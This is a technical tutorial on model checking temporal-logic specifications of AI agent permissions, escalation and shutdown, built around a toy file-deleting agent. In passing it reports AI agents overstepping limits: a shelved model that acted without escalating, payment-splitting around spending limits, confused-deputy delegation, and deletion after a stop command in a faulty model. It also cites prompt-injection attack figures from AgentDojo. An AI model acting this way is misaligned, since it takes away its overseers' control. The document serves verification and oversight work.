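# Model checking temporal-logic specifications of agent permissions and shutdown behaviour

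## Transition systems, temporal formulas and a small example agent

Model checking tests whether a system can ever break a stated rule. An engineer writes a finite model of the system, listing its possible states and the moves between them, and writes the rule as a formula of temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A program called a model checker then searches everything the model can do and either confirms the rule or prints a run that breaks it. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for reasoning about programs in 1977. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, who proposed computation tree logic (CTL) in 1981, shared the 2007 Turing Award with Joseph Sifakis for founding the field. Most applications have been to hardware designs. The standard textbook, *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), gives these typical properties to check: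 freedom from deadlock, invariants (conditions that hold in every reachable state) and request-response properties (every request gets an answer).

Rules for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, often take the same few forms. A permission requirement defines what an agent may do. For example, an assistant that handles someone's mail may read any message but may not delete one without the owner's approval. An escalation requirement defines when the assistant must refer a decision to a human, such as before it pays any bill above 500 euros. A shutdown requirement defines how it stops. For example, once the owner presses the stop button, the assistant must send no more mail and exit.

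In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that fell short in internal tests on "staying within scope and authorization", according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. It released a successor nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). One of the shelved model's faults was missed escalation, in which it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

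### States, steps and the example agent

The model in model checking is a transition system. Katoen (2019), in the RWTH Aachen lecture course *Model Checking*, defines one by a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which state can follow which, a set of initial states, a set of atomic propositions, and a labelling function. A state is a snapshot of the system, such as the current values of all a program's variables and its place in the code. A transition, or step, is a change from one state to another. An atomic proposition is a basic fact that is true or false in a state, and the labelling function gives the facts that are true in each state.

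The example agent below needs a human's approval to delete files. It starts in the `plan` state. The table omits action names because they aren't needed here.

| State | Situation | Label | States that can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan | the agent works out what to do | none | plan, ask, stopping |
| ask | the agent has requested approval and waits | asked | granted, plan, stopping |
| granted | a human has approved the deletion | approved | delete, stopping |
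| delete | the agent deletes the file | delete | plan, stopping |
| stopping | a stop command has arrived | stop | off |
| off | the agent is off | off | off |

That makes six states and 12 steps. The step from ask back to plan represents a refusal. The step from off to off avoids a special case in the theory. Katoen assumes that every state has a successor, so every path is infinite and a halted system repeats its last state.

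The faulty variant of the agent has the same states and labels but adds one step, from stopping to delete. It models a common defect in which work already begun completes after the stop command.

A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the allowed steps. One path of the example agent runs plan, ask, granted, delete, and then plan forever. Its trace is the corresponding sequence of labels: nothing, asked, approved, delete, then nothing forever. The truth of a temporal formula on a path depends only on the trace, so no formula can refer to anything the modeller left out of the labels. Each label describes only the current state, so "approved" is true in granted but no longer true one step later, in delete.

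### Formulas about a single path

LTL adds temporal operators to the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then). In the table, p and q are atomic propositions and the path is s₀, s₁, s₂, ….

| Formula | Reading | Condition on the path |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next, p | p is true in s₁ |
| F p | eventually p | p is true in at least one state, possibly s₀ |
| G p | always p | p is true in every state |
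| p U q | p until q | q is true in some state, and p is true in every state before it |
| p W q | p until q, if q ever comes (weak until) | p U q is true, or G p is true |

The operators nest, so p can itself be a temporal formula. In that case, "p is true in sᵢ" means that p is true of the path from sᵢ onward. For example, G(asked → F approved) means that an approval eventually follows each request.

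On the path plan, ask, granted, delete, plan, plan, … the formulas X asked, F delete and G ¬stop are all true. The formula ¬delete U approved is also true, because approval comes at the third state and no deletion comes before it. If the agent instead stays in plan forever, it never deletes anything, so it breaks no rule about deletion. But ¬delete U approved is false on that path, because U requires approval to arrive eventually. The weak version, ¬delete W approved, is true. Anyone who writes "no deletion until approval" with U therefore also requires, probably by accident, that someone eventually approve a deletion. In general, p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q.

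### All paths, or some path

The model-checking question, written M ⊨ φ, is whether the model M satisfies the formula φ. M satisfies an LTL formula φ when φ is true on every path that starts in an initial state. If φ is false on any such path, M does not satisfy φ, and that path is a counterexample. In *Model Checking for CTL*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, Könighofer says that a counterexample should be easy for a person to understand and have a finite description, because it is used for debugging.

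The "every path" in LTL is silent. CTL writes it out, with two path quantifiers. A means "on all paths from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". In CTL each temporal operator comes directly after a quantifier, so that the two form a pair:

- AG p: p is true in every state the system can reach.
- AF p: whichever way things go, p becomes true at some point.
- EF p: the system can reach a state where p is true.
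- EG p: there is some way to go on forever with p true throughout.

The English words people use for permissions can blur the difference between A and E. In an exercise about a coffee machine, Könighofer's slides translate "The error state may never be reached" as EG ¬err, meaning it is possible that the error never happens. A safety engineer who wrote the same words in a requirement would almost certainly mean AG ¬err, that the error must not happen. If the requirement for the example agent is "the agent may never delete a file", the first reading, EG ¬delete, is true because the agent can plan forever, but the second, AG ¬delete, is false because the agent can go from plan through ask and granted to delete.

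Some requirements need E and have no LTL equivalent. One is AG EF off, which means that off can be reached from every reachable state. It holds for the example agent because plan, ask, granted and delete each have a step to stopping, and stopping leads to off. The nearest LTL formula, GF off, means that every path visits off again and again. This is much stronger, and it is false for the example agent because one path stays in plan forever. For shutdown, AG EF off means that switching the agent off remains possible, but not that anyone will do it.

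There are also LTL formulas with no CTL equivalent, so neither logic contains the other. FG p means that from some point on p is true for good. FG ¬stop is true of the example agent, because a path passes through stopping at most once and then sits in off. The CTL formula that looks like a translation, AF AG ¬stop, is false. It requires that every path come to a point after which no reachable state has the label stop, and on the path that stays in plan a stop command is always one step away. Könighofer makes the argument with a three-state model whose shape matches the agent's plan, stopping and off. (The two logics also differ in what they cost to check.)

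### Safety and liveness

In Könighofer's customary wording, a safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. More precisely, every path that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the agent has deleted a file without approval, nothing it does later will make ¬delete W approved true. For a liveness property, every finite run has some continuation that would satisfy it. F off is a liveness property. Even after the agent has planned for a million steps, F off is not refuted, because the agent might move to stopping next.

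A counterexample to AG p is a finite path from an initial state to a state where p is false. Refuting AF p takes an infinite path on which p is never true, which a checker can give because the model is finite: the path is a finite approach followed by a loop that repeats forever, usually called a lasso. For F off on the example agent, the lasso is the single state plan with its step to itself.

Some formulas combine safety and liveness. Könighofer lists A(p U q) among the liveness properties, which fits the slogan because q must eventually hold. Under the stricter definition, it is a mixture, since p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q, where the first part is safety and the second is liveness. For example, a run in which the agent deletes before any approval violates ¬delete U approved, no matter how the run continues. Shutdown requirements usually mix the two: "after the stop command, no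 more deletions" is a safety property, and "after the stop command, the agent gets to off" is a liveness property.

### One formula checked on both versions

The safety part of that shutdown requirement is

G(stop → G ¬delete)

At every point on the path, if a stop command has arrived, there is no deletion from then on.

The formula holds for the example agent. Only one state, stopping, has the label stop. Its only successor is off, and the only successor of off is off itself. Neither state has the label delete, so a path that enters stopping contains no deletion after the stop. A path that never enters stopping satisfies the formula trivially, because the "if" part is never true. The agent has infinitely many paths, since it can repeat the loop of planning, asking and deleting any number of times before a stop command arrives. But we can prove the formula for all of them by examining only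 two states and the steps out of them, which is why an exhaustive check of infinite behaviour is possible.

In the faulty variant the argument breaks at its second sentence, since stopping now has two successors. A search that works outward from the initial state finds the violation after two steps:

plan → stopping → delete

The deletion comes after the stop, and no continuation can undo that, so the finite run is a complete counterexample.

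This counterexample is slightly odd, because the extra step was supposed to represent work already begun, and in this run the agent had not even asked for approval. The state stopping does not record where the agent came from, so the model lets a deletion follow any stop command, including one that arrives during planning. A modeller can split this state into two, one for an agent that was idle and one for an agent with a deletion in progress, and allow the extra step to delete only from the second. This removes the short run but leaves a longer one, plan → ask → granted → delete → stopping → delete, in which the agent had approval and was partway through the job when the command came. The verdict on the formula is therefore the same. Reading a counterexample includes checking whether the real system could produce it, and here it could produce the longer run but not the short one.

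The two versions of the agent differ in what counts as one step. The example agent treats a deletion as indivisible, so it finishes before a stop command can register. That is a strong assumption if the job is to remove ten thousand files, and the faulty variant drops it. Katoen gives a classic example of the same problem, a protocol meant to keep two people from using a bank account at the same time. The protocol works when each person sets two variables in a single indivisible step. When Katoen splits that step into two assignments, a run of seven states leads to both people using the account at once.

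### What the policy adds

A transition system does not describe how the agent decides. Katoen describes a system as starting in one of its initial states and then repeatedly taking one of the steps available from its current state. These choices are nondeterministic, which means that the model gives no probabilities or reasons for them. A policy is the missing rule for choosing the agent's next action, and it may involve chance or depend on everything that has happened so far. In the plan state, for example, the policy determines whether the agent keeps planning or asks for approval.

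People make some of the choices. A human decides whether the agent moves to *granted* or returns to *plan*, and an operator decides when to send the stop command. LTL and CTL do not distinguish choices by which player makes them, but alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) does.

If a policy takes only steps that the model allows, each of its runs follows a path of the model, so a formula proved for all paths is true of all its runs. The proof of G(stop → G ¬delete) therefore applies to an agent that asks for permission at every opportunity, one that chooses at random among the allowed steps, and one that changes its behaviour after the hundredth deletion.

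A counterexample gives less information about any particular policy. The counterexample for the faulty variant shows that the model allows a deletion after a stop, but a policy that always goes from stopping to off never takes that step, so test runs of that policy would not reveal the fault. A true formula with E gives even less information, because a policy can exclude the path that made the formula true. For example, EF delete holds in the example agent but is false for an agent whose policy is never to ask.

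## Writing permission requirements

The rule "no deletion without approval" leaves open how many deletions one approval covers, whether a human can revoke it, and which file it applies to, and each answer changes the formula.

### Approval before every deletion

The formula ¬delete W approved follows a common pattern called precedence. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue that translates frequent requirements into formulas, gives "S precedes P" as ¬P W S. The example agent satisfies ¬delete W approved because it can enter delete only from granted. The faulty variant violates the formula because the run plan → stopping → delete contains a deletion without prior approval.

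The precedence formula places no condition on a path after the first approval, so one approval covers any number of deletions. For example, the trace approved, delete, delete, delete satisfies the formula. The example agent never deletes more than once per approval, but the refined faulty variant, in which only a deletion already in progress can continue after a stop command, can. In the run plan → ask → granted → delete → stopping → delete, it deletes twice after one approval. The formula is still true of this variant because an approval precedes the first deletion on every path, so the checker reports no fault.

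The freshness formula adds a condition that applies after each deletion:

(¬delete W approved) ∧ G(delete → X(¬delete W approved))

After any deletion, the agent may not delete again until a new approval comes. Without the X operator, the formula would require ¬delete in the same state where delete is true, so every deletion would violate it.

The example agent satisfies the freshness formula. From delete it goes either to stopping, after which it cannot delete, or to plan, from which every route to another deletion passes through granted. The faulty variant fails on the same short run as before. The refined variant now fails too, at the step from stopping back to delete.

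Whether that last verdict is right depends on what a delete state represents. In the refined variant, the second delete state is the rest of a job that a human approved, but the formula counts it as a new deletion. An agent that deletes ten thousand files one at a time under one approval would fail after the first file. If the approval should cover the whole batch, the modeller should give the start of a batch its own label and require fresh approval there.

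### Withdrawal

The freshness formula is true of the trace approved, revoked, delete, in which a human approves a deletion and then revokes the approval, but the agent deletes the file anyway. The faulty variant has the run plan → ask → granted → stopping → delete, followed by plan forever. The formula is true on this run because the approval is recent and unused, even though a stop command came between the approval and the deletion.

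Withdrawal is easiest to write with operators that look backwards. The formula p S q, "p since q", is true now if q was true at some point up to now and p has been true in every state after that point, including the present one. The withdrawal formula is

G(delete → (¬revoked S approved))

Every deletion must come after an approval, with no revocation in between. The example agent has no revoked label, but we can use stop instead, since a stop command is a natural form of revocation. The agent then satisfies the formula, because each deletion comes one step after an approval. The faulty variant violates it on the run above.

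However, the withdrawal formula has lost the freshness condition. The trace approved, delete, delete satisfies it, since nobody revoked anything. To get both, a deletion has to use up the approval just as a revocation cancels it:

G(delete → (¬revoked ∧ Y(¬(revoked ∨ delete) S approved)))

Here Y means "in the previous state". Up to that state there must be an approval with neither a revocation nor another deletion after it.

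Past operators make formulas shorter but do not let LTL express anything new about whole paths. The withdrawal formula is equivalent to (¬delete W approved) ∧ G(revoked → (¬delete W approved)), whose second half is close to the catalogue's pattern for "P is false after Q until R". The backward-looking version is more practical because a program watching the agent can decide it at the moment of the deletion from what has already happened. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built such a program in *LEANGUARD*. It checks each tool call (a request by the agent to run a function, such as one that deletes a file) before the call takes effect. Its policies use three past operators, PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE. In this program, a user's confirmation works once, and only for the exact proposal and data version it was given for.

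An approval can also expire without anyone revoking it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that an agent may export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. The paper's checker passed an export 12 hours after consent, flagged one after 48 hours, and passed one where the user had consented again 10 hours before. The researchers wrote the test logs by hand, so the test shows that the logic can express the rule, but not how well it works in practice. The example agent's steps have no duration, so we would model expiry by adding an "expired" label and treating it like a revocation.

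### Which file the approval was for

All the formulas above are true when a human approves the deletion of a draft and the agent deletes a contract. The proposition "approved" has no place for the name of a file. First-order LTL adds one. It replaces atomic propositions with predicates that take arguments, and it adds the quantifiers ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is):

G ∀f (delete(f) → (¬revoked(f) S approved(f)))

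The formula's usefulness depends on what f stands for. Kekatos and colleagues checked recorded agent runs against the rule that every destructive action needs an earlier approval, with a variable to link the two. In one run the agent searched a database, read a record, called a function named confirm_for_deletion and then deleted. Their translation kept the run number but dropped the functions' arguments, so the checker's input showed only an approval for run 395 followed by a destructive action in run 395, and it reported no violation. It would also have reported no violation if the confirmation had been for a different record.

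They had enough data to write a more precise rule for payments. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, a rule against all transfers without approval flagged 79.2% of successful attacks but also 44.0% of harmless runs. A narrower version, which flagged only transfers to a payee who had not appeared in earlier account records, flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs. The percentages for harmless runs are rough because there were only 25 such runs, all by GPT-4o, an old model. But in a pool of 700 harmless runs by many models, the narrower rule passed 75 that the broad rule had flagged, and by construction it cannot flag a run that the broad rule passes.

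An approval predicate is useful only if someone has a turn in which to approve. AgentDojo's 6,899 recorded runs could not be used to test a rule that ties an approval to its object, because none of them contains an approval. Each run has only one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes data, 1,039 of 1,980 runs contain an explicit permission before the change.

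Permission requirements often link two events by comparing values rather than by a shared name. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule that a shop's assistant may fetch the details of an order only after it has looked up a user by email, and only if that user owns the order. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 77.4% and 83.7% for conformance to policies of this kind. *Sapien* (2026) describes an alternative to temporal logic, in which a policy is a regular expression over tool calls that can store a value from one call and compare it with a value in a later one.

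In model checking, ∀f over a fixed set of ten files is shorthand for ten copies of the formula, one for each file. The model must also record whether each file has an approval, which can multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the agent treats all files alike, the modeller can often track one arbitrary file and group the others together.

### Tasks that end

Paths in the model are infinite, but the record of a real task has a last entry, which changes the meaning of some formulas there. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, studies LTLf, which has the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on finite traces. In LTLf, G p means that p is true at every instant through the last, and F p means that p is true at at least one of those instants. X p means that there is a next instant and p is true at it. X p is therefore false at the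 last instant for every p, even one that is always true. De Giacomo and Vardi use this to define Last, a formula that is true only at the last instant.

This breaks the freshness formula. Suppose a session consists of planning, a request, an approval and finally a deletion. Nothing improper happened, but at the final instant delete is true and X(¬delete W approved) is false, so the formula is violated. Writing delete → (Last ∨ X(¬delete W approved)) fixes this. An engineer who copied the original formula from a model checker to a tool that reads logs would get a false alarm for every session that ends with a deletion. The backward-looking version needs no change because it never refers to an instant after the deletion.

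Other formulas lose their intended meaning on a finite trace. GF p and FG p differ on infinite paths, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace both mean only that p is true at the last instant. A conditional such as G(borrowed → F returned), which requires an agent to give back every temporary right it takes, keeps its meaning and becomes easier to judge, because it is false if the session ends before a borrowed right is returned.

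*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses LTLf for this reason. It treats a session as a finite path and compiles each rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads the agent's actions one by one. A rule like the one above has the status "active" while the agent holds a borrowed right, and "fail" if the session ends before the agent returns it. The system blocks only actions that would make a violation permanent, so it can report that an agent kept a right but cannot make the agent return it.

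An ordinary model checker can still check requirements on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi's translation adds a proposition that is true during the task and false forever after, and it requires the target of every "next" and "until" to occur while that proposition is true. Requirements on finite traces can also include quantifiers. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) gives the example that every reviewer eventually reaches a deadline by which all the submissions they review have evaluations.

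### Never acting without permission and being permitted to act

An agent that never deletes anything satisfies every approval formula so far. If we remove the step from granted to delete in the example agent, the formulas all still hold, but the agent never deletes the files, however often the owner approves.

"The agent never acts without permission" is a claim about all paths. "The agent is permitted to act" is a claim that some step is open to it, and LTL cannot express this. De Giacomo and Vardi meet the same limit when they describe actions that have preconditions. A linear-time formula can require that the precondition was true if the action happened. It cannot require that the action be possible whenever the precondition is true, because it describes only runs that happen. CTL can:

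AG(approved → EX delete)

The EX formula is true if every reachable state with an approval has at least one next state that is a deletion. It is true of the example agent and becomes false when we remove the step from granted to delete. If we replaced EX with AX, every next state after an approval would have to be a deletion. The example agent fails that requirement because a stop command can come first.

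But EX delete expresses that the agent *can* delete. In the faulty variant, EF(stop ∧ EX delete) is true, but this doesn't mean that the agent has permission to delete after a stop command. E expresses permission only if the model's steps are those the rules allow. If they are the steps the software can take, E expresses ability. A model that represents both must mark the steps that are possible but not allowed.

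### Deontic logic

Deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded in its modern form in 1951, has operators for duty and permission. In its standard version, O p means that p is obligatory, O¬p means that p is forbidden, and P p, defined as ¬O¬p, means that p is permitted. The usual semantics assigns to each situation a set of ideal situations, in which everyone does what they should. O p is true if p holds in all the ideal situations, and P p is true if p holds in at least one, so O and P behave like A and E with ideal situations in place of next states. An axiom guarantees at least one ideal situation, so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

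P p expresses weak permission, meaning that no rule forbids p. Strong permission requires a rule that grants p. The difference matters for any action that the rule-writer did not think of. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, describe an email agent with a rule about which messages it may answer. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and sends its answer without breaking the rule, because the rule's vocabulary covers only reading and sending. Leaking the password is weakly permitted but not strongly permitted. Their remedies include forbidding every unlisted action by default. Sankar and colleagues' policies work this way. An action goes ahead only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement is met, no prohibition applies, and the check runs without error. The last condition prevents missing data from producing a permission, as it otherwise could when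 a rule contains a "not".

Two well-known puzzles affect rules for agents, and the first concerns free choice. "You may delete the log or the cache" normally means that the agent may delete either one, as it chooses. In standard deontic logic, P(log ∨ cache) guarantees only that at least one of them is permitted. Adding the missing inference as an axiom would permit too much, because P cache already implies P(cache ∨ contract), so permission to delete the cache would yield permission to delete the contract.

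The other puzzle concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties about what to do after breaking a rule. Roderick Chisholm published it in 1963. Here is a version for the file-deleting agent:

- The agent must not delete without approval.
- If it does not do so, it must not raise an alarm.
- If it does do so, it must raise an alarm.
- It has deleted without approval.

These sentences are consistent in English. A natural translation into standard deontic logic is O¬d, O(¬d → ¬a), d → O a, and d. The first two imply O¬a and the last two imply O a, so the agent must both raise the alarm and not raise it, which the axiom rules out. Writing both conditionals in the same form removes the contradiction, but one of them then follows from another sentence in the list, although in English each adds something new.

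### Reducing prohibition to a violation state

John-Jules Meyer proposed in 1988 that an action is forbidden if doing it leads to a violation. He worked in dynamic logic, where [a]p means that p is true after every way of doing action a, and ⟨a⟩p means that p is true after at least one way of doing it. He needed only one special proposition, V, meaning "a violation has occurred". The CTL column below applies his definitions to a transition system in which the label a marks the states that action a leads to.

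| Norm | Meyer's definition | Test in the current state |
|---|---|---|
| a is forbidden | [a]V | AX(a → V) |
| a is permitted | ⟨a⟩¬V | EX(a ∧ ¬V) |
| a is obligatory | [not a]V | AX(¬a → V) |

To apply this to the faulty variant, we split delete into two states. The state entered from granted has no label V, and the state entered from stopping has it. In stopping, AX(delete → V) is true, so deletion is possible but forbidden. AX(¬off → V) is also true there, so switching off is obligatory. In granted, EX(delete ∧ ¬V) is true, so deletion is permitted. The requirement that the agent never break the rules is AG ¬V, which fails on the run plan → stopping → delete.

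A model checker can therefore handle obligation, prohibition and weak permission without deontic operators. It can also test whether the agent always has a next step that breaks no rule (AG EX ¬V), which standard deontic logic assumes. A rulebook with conflicting duties will fail this test.

The reduction handles contrary-to-duty rules fairly well, because the violation and the repair happen at different times. The formula G(V → F alarm) requires an alarm after each violation and is consistent with AG ¬V. The alarm rule is trivially true on a model that never reaches V, so it is worth checking only on a model that can reach V.

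Encoding permission with V loses some distinctions. An impossible action counts as forbidden. For example, no step leads from plan to delete, so AX(delete → V) is true in plan whatever the rules are. Strong permission needs a separate label for the rule that grants it. EX((log ∨ cache) ∧ ¬V) does not express free choice, because it is true even if only one of the deletions is permitted, so the engineer has to write two EX formulas joined by "and". V is also a single true-or-false label, so AG ¬V fails in the same way for an agent that files a report late and for one that wipes a disk. Using separate labels for separate rules helps. The biggest limitation may be that the modeller decides which states get V. The checker's results are correct for those labels, but it cannot check whether the labels match the rulebook.

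### Access-control policies as transition systems

Organisations already have many permissions written as access-control policies, which specify who may do what to which data. *Security Property Verification by Transition Model* (Hu, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows how to turn these policies into automata that a model checker can search. A static policy, such as a list of who may read each file, becomes an automaton with two states, deny and grant. It starts in deny and moves to grant when a request meets a rule's conditions.

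Policies that depend on the past need more states. In a workflow policy, access P3 is available only after P2, and P2 only after P1. The example agent follows this pattern when it moves from ask to granted to delete. Another of Hu's examples allows access to an object only after a count of accesses passes a threshold. In a third, which Hu calls a Chinese Wall policy, once one person has accessed an object, another person cannot.

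Faults often appear when policies are combined. If two organisations control a file and both must agree to grant access, the combined automaton is the intersection of their automata, which accepts a series of requests only if both automata accept it. If either organisation may grant access, the combined automaton is the union. Hu puts the worst case for n policies running side by side on the order of 2ⁿ states. The checker should look for requests that the combined policy both grants and denies, and for requests that it neither grants nor denies.

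Hu divides the properties to check into safety, such as "no privilege leaks to the wrong person", and liveness, such as "every request gets a decision". The report writes "requests that meet the conditions are granted" in the form AG(p) → AF(q), which means that if p is true in every reachable state, q eventually becomes true. This formula is trivially true if p is false in any reachable state. The formula that matches the accompanying explanation is AG(p → AF q). Hu's procedure for checking liveness looks for a path from each state to a decision. This establishes that a decision always remains possible (AG EF decision), not that every request gets one.

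### Permissions that pass through other agents

Suppose an assistant has no right to delete files but may send tasks to a cleanup agent, which has standing approval to delete anything in a shared folder. The assistant asks the cleanup agent to free some space, and it deletes a contract. Both agents followed their own rules, since the assistant deleted nothing and the cleanup agent had approval. But the assistant has in effect used a right it doesn't have. Security engineers would call the cleanup agent a confused deputy.

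To find this run, a checker needs a model that contains both agents and labels that record on whose behalf each action happens. The requirement can then be that everyone in the chain of requests hold the permission:

G ∀x ∀f ((delete(f) ∧ behalf(x)) → approved(x, f))

Here behalf(x) is true if x carried out the current action, asked for it, or asked someone who asked for it, and so on. The formula therefore allows only what all of these agents are permitted to do, whereas the faulty arrangement used only the last agent's permissions. Request chains of arbitrary length are hard to express because any given first-order formula can follow a chain only up to a fixed length. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a policy system called FORGE, whose recursive rules can trace an event back through any number of earlier events and across agents. Xiao and colleagues point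 out that FORGE's rules have no temporal operators. The rules can require something to happen before an action but not after it.

Barke and Murali list a simpler safeguard: when an agent creates a subagent, the subagent's rights must be a subset of its creator's. This rule does not help with the cleanup agent, because the assistant did not create it. The rule also compares the two sets of rights only at creation. If the owner later withdraws the creator's right to delete, the subagent keeps that right unless another rule removes it from the subagent too.

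Delegation can also make the order of events ambiguous. Barke and Murali consider a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a file and hands it to a subagent, which also acquires it. The run satisfies the rule if the parent's release is logged before the subagent starts, but breaks it if the release is logged after the subagent finishes. For the checker's answer to be meaningful, the modeller therefore has to decide when a right passes from one agent to another.

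Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect such risks to grow as delegation chains lengthen, because each agent may carry out any request that breaks no hard rule and pass small misunderstandings on to the next. A model with a fixed number of agents can cover every chain among them. If agents can create new agents and rights without limit, whether a right can leak is undecidable in general.

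## Writing escalation requirements

An escalation requirement covers the whole exchange with the human, including how the agent asks and what happens if nobody replies. The approval formulas only restrict when an agent may act, so an agent whose request goes unread for a year satisfies all of them.

### Four obligations

In the table, "act" is true while the agent performs a gated action, one that needs approval. "Trigger" is true when the agent has to ask, and "expired" is true when a request has timed out. The default in the last row is refusal.

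| Obligation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ask when the trigger holds | G(trigger → (¬act U (asked ∨ stop))) |
| Do nothing gated until an answer comes | G(asked → (¬act W (approved ∨ refused ∨ expired))) |
| Follow the answer | G(refused → (¬act W approved)) |
| Fall back to the default if no answer comes | G(asked → F(approved ∨ refused ∨ expired ∨ stop)) ∧ G(expired → (¬act W approved)) |

The simpler formula G(trigger → F asked), an instance of the response pattern, is too weak for the first row because it allows the trace trigger, act, asked, in which the agent acts before asking. The second row also allows this trace, since it applies only from the request onward. Using U rules the trace out. It also requires the agent to ask eventually unless a stop command comes first, which is right if a human needs to hear about the trigger, such as a suspected break-in. If the trigger is only the agent's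 own plan to delete a file, the agent may drop the plan, so W is the better choice.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical trigger, in which the agent escalates if its probability of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. A modeller can label the last two conditions from the action itself, but an agent may get around a spending limit by splitting a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a support agent that needs approval for large refunds but could issue a series of small credits instead. Tallam proposes requiring approval for any action that pays out money, whichever tool the agent uses.

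The example agent has no labels for refusal or expiry, because both lead from ask straight back to plan. When the default is refusal, one formula covers the ban on acting in the last three rows:

G(asked → (¬delete W approved))

After asking for approval, the agent must not delete until a human approves, whether the human is still thinking, has refused or has forgotten. The example agent satisfies this requirement, but the faulty variant violates it on the run plan → ask → stopping → delete.

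A language model is a poor substitute for a checker when deciding whether a log satisfies such formulas. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested models on seven temporal patterns, described in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added. None of the three descriptions reliably improved accuracy. The models were very good at labelling individual propositions, so it is sensible to have a model supply the labels and a program evaluate the formula.

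### The Escalate operation

Tallam's architecture has a policy engine that can interrupt an agent at seven points in its loop, from forming a plan to recording what it did. Escalate is one of six ways to interrupt. Escalate takes three inputs: the current state of execution, the context for the decision, and the authority that will decide, which may be a human, an agent with more rights or an external workflow. It registers a pending request with that authority and suspends the agent until a response arrives. In the example agent, calling Escalate is the step from plan to ask. The agent stays in ask while the request is pending and leaves ask when it resumes.

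The reviewer's response is one of the same six operations, so it can do more than approve or reject. For example, a reviewer may narrow the agent's rights or modify the proposed action. After a modification, the label "approved" has to refer to the modified action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) addresses a related problem, an action that changes while the agent waits. Its API saves the complete call when the agent asks for approval, and runs the saved version after approval. It also suspends only the call that needs approval, so the agent can do other work while it waits. The second obligation allows this, since it bans only gated actions. A model of such an agent needs a "pending" label that can be true while the agent plans.

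Escalate has no time limit. Pause has an optional timeout, and Defer, which waits for a condition to become true, has a deadline. When that deadline passes, the engine evaluates the action again and often returns Pause or Escalate, so a deferred action can also end up waiting indefinitely for a human.

### A human who may never answer

To represent this, we add a step from ask to ask. The requirement that every wait ends is

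G(asked → F ¬asked)

The wait ends with an approval, a refusal or a stop command. The formula was true of the original agent, where every step out of ask leads to a state without the label. That result depended on the assumption that a system that can take a step eventually takes one, which van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) call progress in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*. LTL and CTL build this assumption in by considering only infinite paths. Since the original agent could not stay in ask, modelling it this way assumed that somebody would end the wait. With the loop on ask, the formula is false, and the counterexample is a lasso that goes from plan to ask and stays there forever.

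A fairness assumption excludes paths of this kind. Katoen (2019), in *Lecture #14*, defines three forms, in which Φ means that something is possible and Ψ means that it happens:

| Form | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | GF Ψ | it happens infinitely often |
| Strong | GF Φ → GF Ψ | if it is possible infinitely often, it happens infinitely often |
| Weak | FG Φ → GF Ψ | if it is possible without interruption from some point on, it happens infinitely often |

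Weak fairness is enough for the example agent because the human can answer at any time while the agent waits. If Φ is "asked" and Ψ is "¬asked", the assumption excludes the path that stays in ask forever, and the requirement holds on every remaining path.

However, this proof is circular. In a model this small, the assumption and the requirement are both equivalent to GF ¬asked, so the checker has only proved what the modeller assumed. The assumption becomes useful when the requirement depends on more than the human. Suppose two approvers can each answer a request by escalating it to the other, as Tallam's interface permits, and assume that neither leaves a request unanswered forever. The requirement that every request gets a decision still fails, because the approvers can pass a request back and forth forever while each responds promptly. The assumption rules out the uninteresting counterexamples,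 in which an approver never answers, so the checker finds this design fault.

If the approver can answer only during office hours, strong fairness is needed to exclude a path on which the approver ignores the request every day. Weak fairness allows that path because the opportunity to answer recurs every day but is never continuous.

According to Katoen, a fairness assumption that is too strong excludes reasonable paths and makes a verdict of "true" unreliable, while with one that is too weak, a verdict of "false" may rest on an unreasonable path. Van Glabbeek and Höfner warn that careless use of fairness can yield false results. In the example agent, on a path that never enters stopping, a stop command is always possible but never comes. If a modeller applies weak fairness to every action, including stop commands, this excludes all such paths and makes F off true, although nothing obliges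 an operator to issue a stop command.

Fairness assumptions normally don't affect safety properties, provided that every finite run can continue in a fair way (Katoen's condition). The assumption GF approved (approvals keep coming forever) breaks this condition because no approval can follow a stop. It excludes every path on which the agent stops, so G ¬stop (no stop command ever arrives) is true on the paths that remain.

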